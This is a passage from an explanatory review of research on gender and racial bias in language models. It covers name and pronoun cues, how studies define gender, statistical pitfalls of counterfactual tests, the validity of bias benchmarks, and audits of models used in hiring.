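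Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, tested how models resolve such conflicts. They wrote 19,800 short texts that combined men's, women's and neutral names with "he", "she" or a neopronoun (a newly coined pronoun such as "xe"). They then asked five models to infer from the pronouns whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the pronoun.

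| Model | Man's name with "she" | Woman's name with "he" | Man's name with a neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.5 | 41.7 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 63.1 | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.9 | 52.8 | 77.6 |

Claude 4 Sonnet classified 98.5% of the people called "he" as male when they had a man's name, but 41.7% when they had a woman's name. So if a researcher swaps the name in a file but not the pronouns, one model may classify the person as a woman and another as a man. The scoring also treats pronouns as proof of identity, but someone who uses "xe" may not be non-binary.

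### How researchers define gender

For *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) read 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing. They collected 126 of these in 2020 and sampled another 50 from 2020 and 2021. In 86 papers, the researchers never said what they meant by gender, although their methods implied a meaning. Nine more papers neither stated nor implied one. Of the 176 papers, 159 used only two gender categories, though the share fell from 94% in the first batch to 82% in the second.

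Devinney and colleagues also recorded what the papers used as a sign of gender. Pronouns were the most common, in 52 papers, followed by lists of gendered words in 46. First names appeared in 29. Some word lists included "uterus" and "penis", which mixes up gender with anatomy. One well-known method for removing bias deliberately kept the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", although some men have ovaries.

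*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), a newer review of 189 papers on bias in AI from the previous ten years, found much the same. Of the 151 papers that dealt with gender, 138 (91%) considered only men and women, and 114 of those mentioned this as a limitation. In the earlier review, only about a fifth of the first batch and a third of the second had acknowledged that gender is not binary without changing their methods to match. The two reviews selected papers differently and their periods overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers now acknowledge the limitation more often, though most still don't address it.

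Researchers who count only men and women usually cite the limits of their data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders of workers in model-written stories with American employment statistics for 2025. Those statistics count only men and women, so the study does too, and it states that its conclusions exclude non-binary people. This is reasonable for a comparison with those statistics, but the justification is weaker for a test of résumé screening, where the researcher writes the prompts and needs no official count.

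A study can define gender carefully and still code it in a way that hides differences between answers. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models to imagine the writer of childish phrases about, for example, a favourite doll or action figure. They define gender as the social category that the model attributes to the writer, not as biological sex. But they code "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5, so a model that answers "non-binary" ten times gets the same average as one that answers "girl" five times and "boy" five times. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado criticises a related problem in older methods based on word vectors, which treat the relation between genders as symmetrical and zero-sum.

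### The case against reading gender from names

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that researchers should not infer anyone's gender from a name, partly because the guess may be wrong. They argue that only the people themselves can say whether a label is right, and that accuracy measured in one country or profession does not carry over to another. They cite a study by Lockhart and colleagues, who compared what name-based software guessed with how nearly 20,000 people who had published social science articles described themselves. Overall error rates for gender and race ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. For non-binary people the error rate is almost always 100%, because most such software has no category for them.

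Ambiguous names make gender harder to infer. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, and many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in Latin letters. If 60% of people named Miaoran are women, software that labels all of them as women is wrong about the other 40%. Leaving out people with ambiguous names changes who is in the sample.

When software labels people's gender, its errors fall mostly on people with uncommon or non-Western names and on trans and non-binary people. Even in a large sample, the result may therefore be roughly right on average and badly wrong for those groups. If the errors were random, a few of them would be tolerable for many purposes. Suppose an employer interviews 50% of men and 40% of women, the two groups are the same size, and software mislabels a random 5% of each. The measured rates are then 49.5% and 40.5%,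 so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.

Gautam and colleagues also object on ethical grounds. Inferring gender from names often misgenders trans people, and some published datasets list scientists under a former name or the wrong gender. Gautam and colleagues cite legal scholars who deny that American law recognises a single "legal name", so treating that name as decisive would not settle Elena's case either.

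However, they accept studies of what a model associates with "Marius" and studies of how people perceive names. They consider it "marginally acceptable" to use invented people to draw broader conclusions about gender bias, because this harms no real individual but reinforces the idea that a name reveals a gender. They reject drawing conclusions about real people's gender from names alone. Most of the résumé experiments described so far fall into the marginally acceptable group. These experiments measure how a model responds to a name that people perceive as a woman's, which is meaningful even though some people with that name are not women.

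Devinney and colleagues rate pronouns among the more reliable signs of gender in English, but caution that people who use the same pronoun do not all have the same gender.

### Sex, gender and illness

In a medical prompt, changing "male" to "female" alters both the patient's apparent gender and the anatomy a doctor would expect. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) tests how closely models associate the two. Its approach comes from the philosopher Judith Butler's theory of gender performativity, which holds that people create gender through repeated acts, including ways of speaking, and that gender does not simply follow from the body.

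Researchers tested 16 open models with 60 million to 71 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each prompt was the beginning of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and the prompts covered five characteristics typical of each sex. For each prompt, the researchers computed the probability of seven endings, which were "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous North Americans. The most probable of the seven was always "a man" or "a woman".

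Hafner and colleagues then compared the log probabilities of conventional pairings, such as testosterone with "a man", with those of all other pairings. The conventional pairings were more probable in every model. The difference ranged from 0.42 in the smallest model to 3.22 in Mixtral, the second largest, and its rank correlation with model size was 0.89.

This score is flawed because it counts "genderqueer" as unconventional after every characteristic. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the characteristic would still score above zero if it gave "genderqueer" a low probability because the word is rare. Another comparison in the same paper gives better evidence that the models link gender to anatomy, because it keeps the ending fixed and changes only the characteristic, for instance from testosterone to estrogen. "A man" was mostly more probable after the male characteristics and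 "a woman" after the female ones, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models.

As a baseline, the researchers also computed the probability of 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". Mixtral consistently gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than the median noun. This may be partly because rare words are split into more tokens, and each extra token lowers a word's probability.

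Comparing only men and women can miss associations with trans and non-binary terms, and the results for illness show this most clearly. The prompts had the form "The person who is nonbinary has", and the endings were 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses. Compared with "a man", most models associated the trans and non-binary terms more with mental than with physical illness. For "a woman", this pattern appeared in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral, so comparing only "a man" with "a woman" in Llama would have shown no such pattern.

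Hafner and colleagues worry that a model with these associations might attribute a trans patient's physical symptoms to mental illness. They did not test any diagnoses or compare the associations with real rates of illness. Their results therefore show what the models have learned to predict in a sentence, which may or may not affect the models' medical advice.

### "They" and neopronouns

Models have become much better at using the pronouns they are told to use. The original version of Tang and colleagues' benchmark tested older models, whose accuracy was about 76% for "he" and "she", 31% for "they" and 8% for neopronouns. In July 2025, Tang and colleagues gave newer models a statement of a person's pronouns and a sentence with a gap to fill. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time for "they" and between 95.3% and 98.9% for the eight neopronouns, about as often as for "he". DeepSeek-V3 was right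 only 24.0% of the time for "they" and 21.0% for "he", but with a few worked examples it reached 99.7% for "they" and 77.9% for "he". Its low scores without examples were probably due more to the task's format than to any difficulty with non-binary people.

Models behave differently when the prompt contains no pronoun. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave 22 models sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" and counted the pronouns in the continuations. No model used a neopronoun. "They" rarely exceeded 30% for hobbies and character traits, or 10% for occupations. For occupations, Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%.

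Shan and colleagues also put eleven sets of pronouns into 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy was fairly stable across pronouns in most models, so a model that never uses "xe" unprompted can still solve a problem about someone with that pronoun. Tests of how a model refers to people can therefore give different results from tests of how well it serves them.

In a third situation, the model rewrites a text that already contains the pronouns and only has to keep them. For *ProText* (2026), Kotek, Bowler and colleagues had 100 people in Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short English texts. Each text referred to its main character by a name, an occupation, a title or a family relationship, and used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text once as journalism and once as humour.

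The models misgendered fewer than 5% of the characters the text called "he" or "she". When the text used "they" or no pronoun, they often introduced "he" or "she", usually along stereotypical lines, so a nurse became "she" and a doctor "he". For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", "he" was more common. Titles and family terms caused more errors than names and occupations. One text described Mrs. Thompson with the words "they've been on top of everything". GPT-4o changed this to "she" but kept "they" inside a quotation. The writer had used "they" throughout, and the model had been told only to change the style, though "she" is arguably a natural match for "Mrs."

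Two models and two prompts are a small basis for general conclusions. Kotek reports in a blog post that reviewers asked for more of both, and expects the results would be the same. The texts also leave out some of the hardest cases. None of them uses "she" for someone with a stereotypically male name, such as James, because writers found such combinations confusing. There are also no neopronouns, because none of the writers used them.

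Changing "she" to "they" to add a non-binary applicant to a counterfactual pair can lead a model to treat one person as several. One text in *ProText* introduces a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, and adds that "they seem fine". Gemini changed him to "the Jacksons". "They" can also mean just that the writer doesn't know the person's gender. Stating that the applicant is non-binary, as Tamkin and colleagues did in their hypothetical decisions, avoids both problems, but few real applications contain such a statement.

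### What a two-valued variable measures

Let m stand for a man's cue, such as the name Daniel, and w for a woman's cue, such as Rachel. A test with only these two values estimates the average effect

E[Y(w)] - E[Y(m)]

Let t be a third cue, such as a statement that the applicant is non-binary. Y(t) does not appear in this formula, so the result does not constrain it. For example, a model could give Daniel and Rachel the same rating and rate every non-binary applicant two points lower.

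The formula also averages over everything else that varies in the files, including the race and age that the names suggest. Suppose a model recommends interviews at these rates:

| | Man's name | Woman's name | Effect of the woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| Black names | 50% | 46% | -4 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An auditor who reports only the last row, which averages over race within each gender, will conclude that gender makes no difference, although White women get the most interviews and Black women the fewest. A separate test of race would find a four-point gap in favour of White names, but would not show that the gap exists only among women.

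Scholars use the term intersectional for effects like this, which depend on a combination of attributes. Few studies test for them. Ghosh and Wilson found that 34 of the 189 papers they reviewed examined gender together with race or ethnicity, and Devinney and colleagues found that papers covering several attributes nearly always analysed them one at a time.

Intersectional effects also require more data to measure. In the table, the difference between the two effects is -4 - 4 = -8 points. If each of the four cells has n independent answers and the rates are near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5/√n for the average effect and about 1/√n for the difference. The auditor therefore needs four times as many answers to estimate the difference as precisely as the average.

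Averaging over models can also hide opposite effects. Bolzoni and Capraro scored each model's guesses about the young writers' gender from 0 (always the stereotypical gender) to 1 (always the opposite). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.31 for feminine phrases and 0.01 for masculine ones, so it was much more likely to attribute a phrase about a doll to a boy than one about an action figure to a girl. Mistral Small 4 showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.16 for feminine phrases and 0.39 for masculine ones. The averages across all ten models are 0.17 and 0.13, which alone would suggest that models treat the two kinds of phrase nearly alike.

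Adding categories increases the number of comparisons. With k categories there are k(k - 1)/2 pairs, so two categories give one comparison and four give six. The next table shows how this affects the size of a study. It assumes that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting any given difference of five percentage points and applies the Bonferroni correction, that about half of the model's answers are yes, and that all answers are independent.

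| Groups | Contrasts | Threshold for p | Answers per group | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 genders | 1 | 0.05 | 1,570 | 3,100 |
| 4 genders | 6 | 0.0083 | 2,420 | 9,700 |
| 4 genders × 4 races | 120 | 0.0004 | 3,820 | 61,000 |

An experiment with 61,000 applications would be a huge undertaking with employers but is feasible with a language model, and some of the studies of cues used millions of prompts. Auditors can also need fewer answers if they choose in advance which groups to compare. Comparing three groups with a single reference group takes three tests instead of the six needed to compare every pair, though it leaves the differences among those three groups untested.

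### Claims limited to one contrast

A study can reasonably test only men's and women's names. If the experiment assigned the names at random, the difference in the model's outputs is valid evidence about those names, and adding a non-binary group would not change it. Discrimination against women is worth detecting even if the study detects nothing else. The narrow scope becomes a problem when the conclusion is broader than the comparison, for example when a study of 40 American first names concludes that a model "has no gender bias".

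In their second experiment, Bolzoni and Capraro asked GPT-5.5 whether it would be acceptable to torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The question states the victim's gender instead of implying it through a name. Across 50 answers to each version, collected in the consumer app in May 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.22 for "a woman" and 5.44 for "a man", a difference of 4.22 points. This effect is large, but it was measured only with this question. It does not show how the model would treat a non-binary victim, or whether it would favour a woman who applied for a job.

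A claim about hiring should likewise name the model, the task, the exact cues, and the range of races and ages those cues suggest. It should also give the direction and size of the difference, with its uncertainty. For example, a study might report that replacing 40 first names common among White American men with 40 common among White American women lowered a model's interview rate by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 3. If the interval ran from -1 to 1 instead, the data would be evidence against a gap of more than about one point between those two sets of names, but would not show how the model treats Black women, older women or anyone who uses "they".

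## When a difference in output counts as bias

An effect estimate, such as a two-point drop in a model's interview rate under women's names, measures how a cue changed the output. Calling that change bias adds two claims, that it leaves somebody worse off and that nothing justifies it. Researchers often fail to separate these three claims, but even a carefully limited estimate supports only the first.

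### From an effect to a wrong

Suppose a patient describes severe back pain, and changing the name from Daniel to Rachel raises the probability that a model recommends an opioid from 0.4 to 0.5. Researchers can establish this effect by randomly assigning names across enough requests. Judging whether it benefits Rachel requires an assumption about the drug. Opioids relieve pain but can cause addiction, so the change helps her if she needs one and may hurt her if she doesn't. Calling the difference unjustified requires another assumption, that men and women with these symptoms should get the same treatment. A doctor could accept the estimate and still reject either assumption.

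A claim of disadvantage also needs a point of comparison. *FAIRE* (2025), a test of résumé scoring, compared résumés carrying a gender cue with the originals. For human-resources jobs, GPT-4o-mini lowered its scores by 0.52 points when the cue suggested a man and by 0.34 when it suggested a woman. The woman does better than the man by 0.18 points, yet both do worse than the applicant whose gender the model wasn't told. (Some of the drop may come from the edit itself, as a paraphrase baseline could show.)

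The premise about justification can go into the formula. If Y(w) and Y(m) are the outputs under a woman's and a man's cue, then

Unjustified difference = E[Y(w)] - E[Y(m)] - δ

where δ is the difference that the facts of the case justify. A name-swap test that treats every gap as bias sets δ to zero. For a warehouse job this is easy to defend, but it is still an assumption, and no amount of data on the model's outputs can test it.

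### When the outputs should differ

In medicine, δ is sometimes large. Suppose good practice is to offer a pregnancy test to every woman of childbearing age with sudden abdominal pain, and to no man. If a model recommends the test to 85% of the women and none of the men, the effect of the cue is 0.85 and δ is 1, so the unjustified difference is -0.15. The model distinguishes too little between women and men. If δ were set to zero, the full 0.85 would count as bias, and a model that never recommended a pregnancy test would get a perfect score. Anatomy justifies the difference, but a name or pronoun only suggests a patient's anatomy. A trans man may be pregnant, so even a δ that is right for most patients is wrong for some.

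Legal questions raise the same problem. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a shop that bans its staff from wearing head coverings. American law generally requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the shop may be able to refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab. A model that gives the same answer about both misinforms a Muslim applicant about her rights.

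Wang and colleagues note that "discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to treat them unjustly, and that tests of language models tend not to distinguish the two. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. One of the 32 was DiscrimEval, Tamkin and colleagues' set of yes-or-no decision questions. It includes decisions about going on a date, where equal treatment would mean being equally willing to date people of any gender or age, a rule few people would want for themselves.

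One set of eight benchmarks tests whether a model treats groups differently only when it should. Each has 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with questions that facts can settle, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four are normative, with questions that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

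Let A be the number of questions in the first half where the model picks the right group, and F the number in the second half where it wrongly singles out a group. The two measures are

- Difference awareness = A / 1,000
- Contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A model with A = 600 and F = 300 scores 0.60 on the first measure and 600/900, or 0.67, on the second. Random guessing scores one third on both. A model that always treats the groups alike scores zero for difference awareness, even if it does well on a conventional test.

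Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. On DiscrimEval and BBQ, a popular multiple-choice test of stereotypes, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1. On the new benchmarks, the same two models rarely exceeded 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but capability did not correlate with difference awareness. Prompts that told the model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to also draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

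The descriptive results are more convincing than the normative ones. A model that gets employment law wrong is mistaken under any view of fairness, whereas reasonable people reject the expected answers to some normative questions. One such question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and an opponent of affirmative action would score badly on it by design. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share. The suite also leaves out medicine, where ignoring differences between groups may do the most harm.

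### What each outcome stands for

Researchers also have to choose which output to measure. Each common choice is an indirect measure of a harm, so researchers have to assume a link between the output and the harm. They can state this assumption and sometimes check it.

| Outcome | Harm it may stand for | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one applicant | Losing an interview | The gap moves people across the employer's cut-off |
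| Recommended salary | Lower pay | The employer or applicant acts on the figure |
| Choice between two people | Losing the job | The employer really compares them in this way |
| Tone or wording of a reply | Less useful or less respectful help | The difference matters to the reader |
| Reward model's rating | Unequal treatment by a later model | Training passes the difference on |

To work out the first row, suppose men's scores follow a bell curve and women's scores follow the same curve shifted down by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the employer interviews everyone above the men's median, 50% of men and 46% of women get interviews. If the cut-off is raised so that only the top 10% of men get interviews, 8.4% of women do. A woman's chance of an interview is therefore 8% lower than a man's at the first cut-off and 16% lower at the second, although the gap in scores is the same.

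A model can favor a group on one outcome and disadvantage it on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less. Some models recommended about 89 cents for a woman for every dollar for a man. An auditor would therefore report a bias against men or against women depending on whether they recorded only hiring or only pay. The two biases don't cancel out, because a woman whom the model would also have hired under a man's name still gets less money.

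*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared three tasks and, according to Keita and colleagues, found the strongest bias in salary negotiation advice and negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions. In their own study, Keita and colleagues compared several outputs for the same résumés. They warn that earlier studies may disagree because they measured different outputs rather than because they tested different models.

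Comparing only the salaries that models suggest can miss other differences in their advice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) put 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice to four models, varying the person's gender, age and occupation, and recorded both the pay and the other employment terms in the replies. Recording both is useful because a model could suggest the same salary to everyone and still tell women to ask for flexible hours and men to ask for a bonus. Whether flexible hours are worse than a bonus depends on what the person asking wants, so it is hard to say whether this difference is a disadvantage without knowing that.

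With free text, some researchers measure how similar two replies are and treat low similarity as a sign of unfairness. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a measure but acknowledges that two different replies may both be appropriate, and that a subtle bias may go unnoticed when replies are similar. The tester has to set the similarity threshold and decide what counts as a violation. Having another language model judge the replies doesn't solve the problem. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) treats its judge's scores as rough indicators because the judge may have the same stereotypes as the model under test.

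A reward model's rating is the output furthest from any harm, since users never see it. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of the same response and check whether the rating changes. Such a preference could cause harm if training carries it into the finished model, which depends on the kind of preference. The constant bonus that Demir and colleagues found for white and male prompts cancels out when training compares replies to the same prompt. But their reward model also preferred replies tailored to the demographic group in the prompt, even when the request gave no reason to tailor them. That preference does affect training, because it rewards the model for answering the two groups differently. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also reports that some reward models systematically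 reward harmful stereotypes, which is a fault even if every user gets the same stereotype.

### Whether a bias score measures bias

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that researchers often skip these steps. They sorted the harms into two main kinds. Allocational harms occur when a system distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly. Representational harms occur when it demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to acknowledge it. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others measured stereotypes and cited hypothetical later effects, typically on résumé filtering. About a third of the 146 papers had no apparent moral motivation and often focused only on system performance.

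Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also ask them to treat representational harms as bad in themselves, even when they don't lead to a loss such as a lost job. Practice has moved towards the first request, perhaps because of it. The hiring studies described earlier measure a decision, though a hypothetical one, but many of them don't explain why the behaviour is harmful.

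*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four benchmarks made of paired sentences and finds that it was often unclear what the pairs were supposed to measure. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair from one of these benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, in which one sentence says that people in trailer parks are alcoholics and the other says the same of people in mansions. The pair is meant to capture a stereotype about poverty. But trailer parks and mansions differ in more than their residents' income, and a model may assign the first sentence a higher probability partly because people repeat the stereotype in order to criticise it. Averaging over a thousand such pairs gives a precise result but doesn't clarify what is being measured.

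Whether a difference in output counts as bias is a question of what social scientists call construct validity, or whether a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture. *BiAxisBias* (2026) notes that validity concerns the interpretation of a score, and a score can be perfectly repeatable without being valid.

One way to check a bias benchmark is to see whether it agrees with others that test the same concept. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two bias benchmarks often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. A benchmark's ranking for gender bias was more similar to its own ranking for racial bias than to another benchmark's ranking for gender bias, so the rankings depended more on the benchmark's design than on which group the bias concerned.

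BBQ was particularly poor at separating bias from weak reasoning. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

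Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details that include race and gender, and penalises it if the predictions differ between groups. Models that did better on tests of knowledge tended to do worse on this benchmark, perhaps because a model with more accurate information about actual inequality predicts larger gaps. The benchmark can't distinguish between correctly predicting that women earn less on average and using that prediction to set a woman's salary, which would be discrimination.

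Bias tests may agree poorly because they measure different harms, a possibility Desai and colleagues allow for, so low agreement doesn't prove that the tests are badly made. If they do measure different harms, it would be a mistake to call any one of them "the" bias score. General ability may also drive some of the correlations, and the study did not control for it.

Lum and colleagues gave seven models three short, artificial tests, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, and three longer, more realistic writing tasks (bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners). All six measured links between gender and occupation. The least biased model on an artificial test was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than expected by chance, which is one time in seven. Results on one realistic task also largely failed to predict results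 on the others. Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but someone buying a model for one purpose would be unwise to rely on a bias score measured for another.

### An irrelevant sentence

A valid score should also stay about the same when the prompt changes in small ways unrelated to the concept. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether models choose different pronouns when a prompt looks like a test of gender bias. They described people by physical attributes, such as long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an explicit instruction. They measured the change as half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". If these probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the result is ½(0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5, meaning that half of the probability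 has moved.

For most of the six open models, the average was around 0.5. When the prompt looked more like a test, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely. These changes looked larger when measured by the pronouns the models chose than by the underlying probabilities. Gao and Kreiss also reworded the prompts of two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, and the measured bias shifted significantly and sometimes reversed. The models may have learned that text that explicitly discusses gender uses "they" more often, so Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detect that they are being tested.

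Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026, *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*) kept the test sentence the same and put another sentence before it. In one of their 360 templates, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has completed a repair, and the model must choose the pronoun, which refers to the mechanic. The added sentence refers to the customer's car as "her car" or "his car", which gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

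Without the added sentence, the choices of four of the five open models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is, which is the usual evidence of a stereotype. The correlation weakened when the sentence was added, and in most cases it disappeared. In most models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's, and the models tended to repeat it. The customer's pronoun may have some relevance to a writer, since giving the mechanic the other pronoun would help readers tell the two people apart, but that would be a reason to avoid repetition.

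Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each template has a stable underlying bias that the context only shifts up or down. For between 19% and 52% of template pairs, depending on the model, the choices still depended on the context after the analysis allowed for any general shift. In those cases, no single correction could turn a result from isolated sentences into a prediction for longer texts. The models had to choose between two pronouns, and the study did not test people, who might also be less consistent than expected. Still, a claim like "this model thinks mechanics are men" describes a model and a prompt together, and an auditor who tests only isolated sentences has little basis for applying it to a conversation.

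### Harms with no pair to compare

Comparing a model's answers to two prompts cannot detect some harms. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells everyone that employers may dismiss staff for being pregnant. Swapping the name Daniel for Rachel in the prompt doesn't change the answer, but nearly all the people who lose their jobs without challenging the dismissal will be women.

In other cases the prompt contains no attribute to swap. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and nothing indicated its gender. The researchers recorded the pronouns in 23,800 stories and compared them with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all stories, and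 the last is the percentage of animals called "she" among those called either "he" or "she".

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
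| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The models' animals were 2.2% feminine, 40.6% masculine and 57.2% neither. Of the 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. No single story is objectionable, since a bear may as well be male as female. Any harm would come from the stories as a whole, through what a child who hears many of them comes to expect of a main character.

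The estimand here is a share, P(feminine | prompt), and judging it requires a standard. People also do badly when measured against an even split. Finkley and colleagues emphasise a comparison with people, in which models were six times less likely to write a feminine animal. This overstates the gap because the survey of people used only the river story, while the models' 2.2% covers four settings. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine and 31.6% masculine. On that story, the models were closer to five times less likely than people to write a feminine animal, and they also wrote fewer masculine animals than people did.

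Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral language, which developers may have encouraged to reduce bias, can worsen the shortage of female characters. Their figures for cats support this. People made cats feminine more often than any other animal, and in the river stories the models left 89% of cats without a gender, compared with 53% for people. The comparison between models is evidence against the argument. OLMo left gender out most often, yet when it assigned one, it was feminine 22% of the time, close to the human figure. GPT-5.1 left gender out least often, and the gender it assigned was almost always masculine. Neutral wording clearly doesn't correct the shortage of female characters, but these results don't establish that it contributes to it.

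## What hiring audits show about systems in use

Some audits of language models in hiring find that the models favour White applicants and men, some find that they favour Black applicants and women, and some find no clear difference. An employer or regulator has to work out why the audits disagree before they can tell which result applies to a particular screening tool.

### Three audits with different results

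Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that three embedding models usually favoured résumés with White names. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to convert a job description and a set of résumés, then pick the résumés whose lists are closest to the job description's. Wilson and Caliskan put 120 first names on more than 500 résumés and compared the résumés with job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favoured White names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). Résumés with Black men's names did worst, as Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also reports. These percentages count the tests in which one group did significantly better, so they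 measure how often the models preferred a group, not by how much.

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An and colleagues, VoxDev, 2025) reports a more mixed result. Five chat models, including GPT-3.5, scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names, experience, education and skills. The models scored women higher, and Black men lower, than White men with similar qualifications. At a given cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Comparing only Black with White names would have averaged the gain for Black women with the loss for Black men.

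The June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, also tested race. It ran 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5's answer was yes for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. The gap of 2.12 percentage points is close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap.

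The table gives the gaps for five of the models in percentage points. Positive numbers favour White applicants or men, and asterisks mark gaps that are not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of models.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | -1.04 | -2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | -0.67 | -0.18* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | -0.37* | -0.03* |
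| GPT-5.4-mini | -0.14* | +0.11* |

### Model, task, cue and pool

All the models in this audit saw the same jobs, profiles and names, so the differences between them must come from the models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment training first turned a preference for White names into one for Black names, and then brought the newest models closer to neutral. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also suspect this training. Comparisons of models before and after alignment training support the first part of this explanation, since the advantages for women and Black candidates were considerably larger after it.

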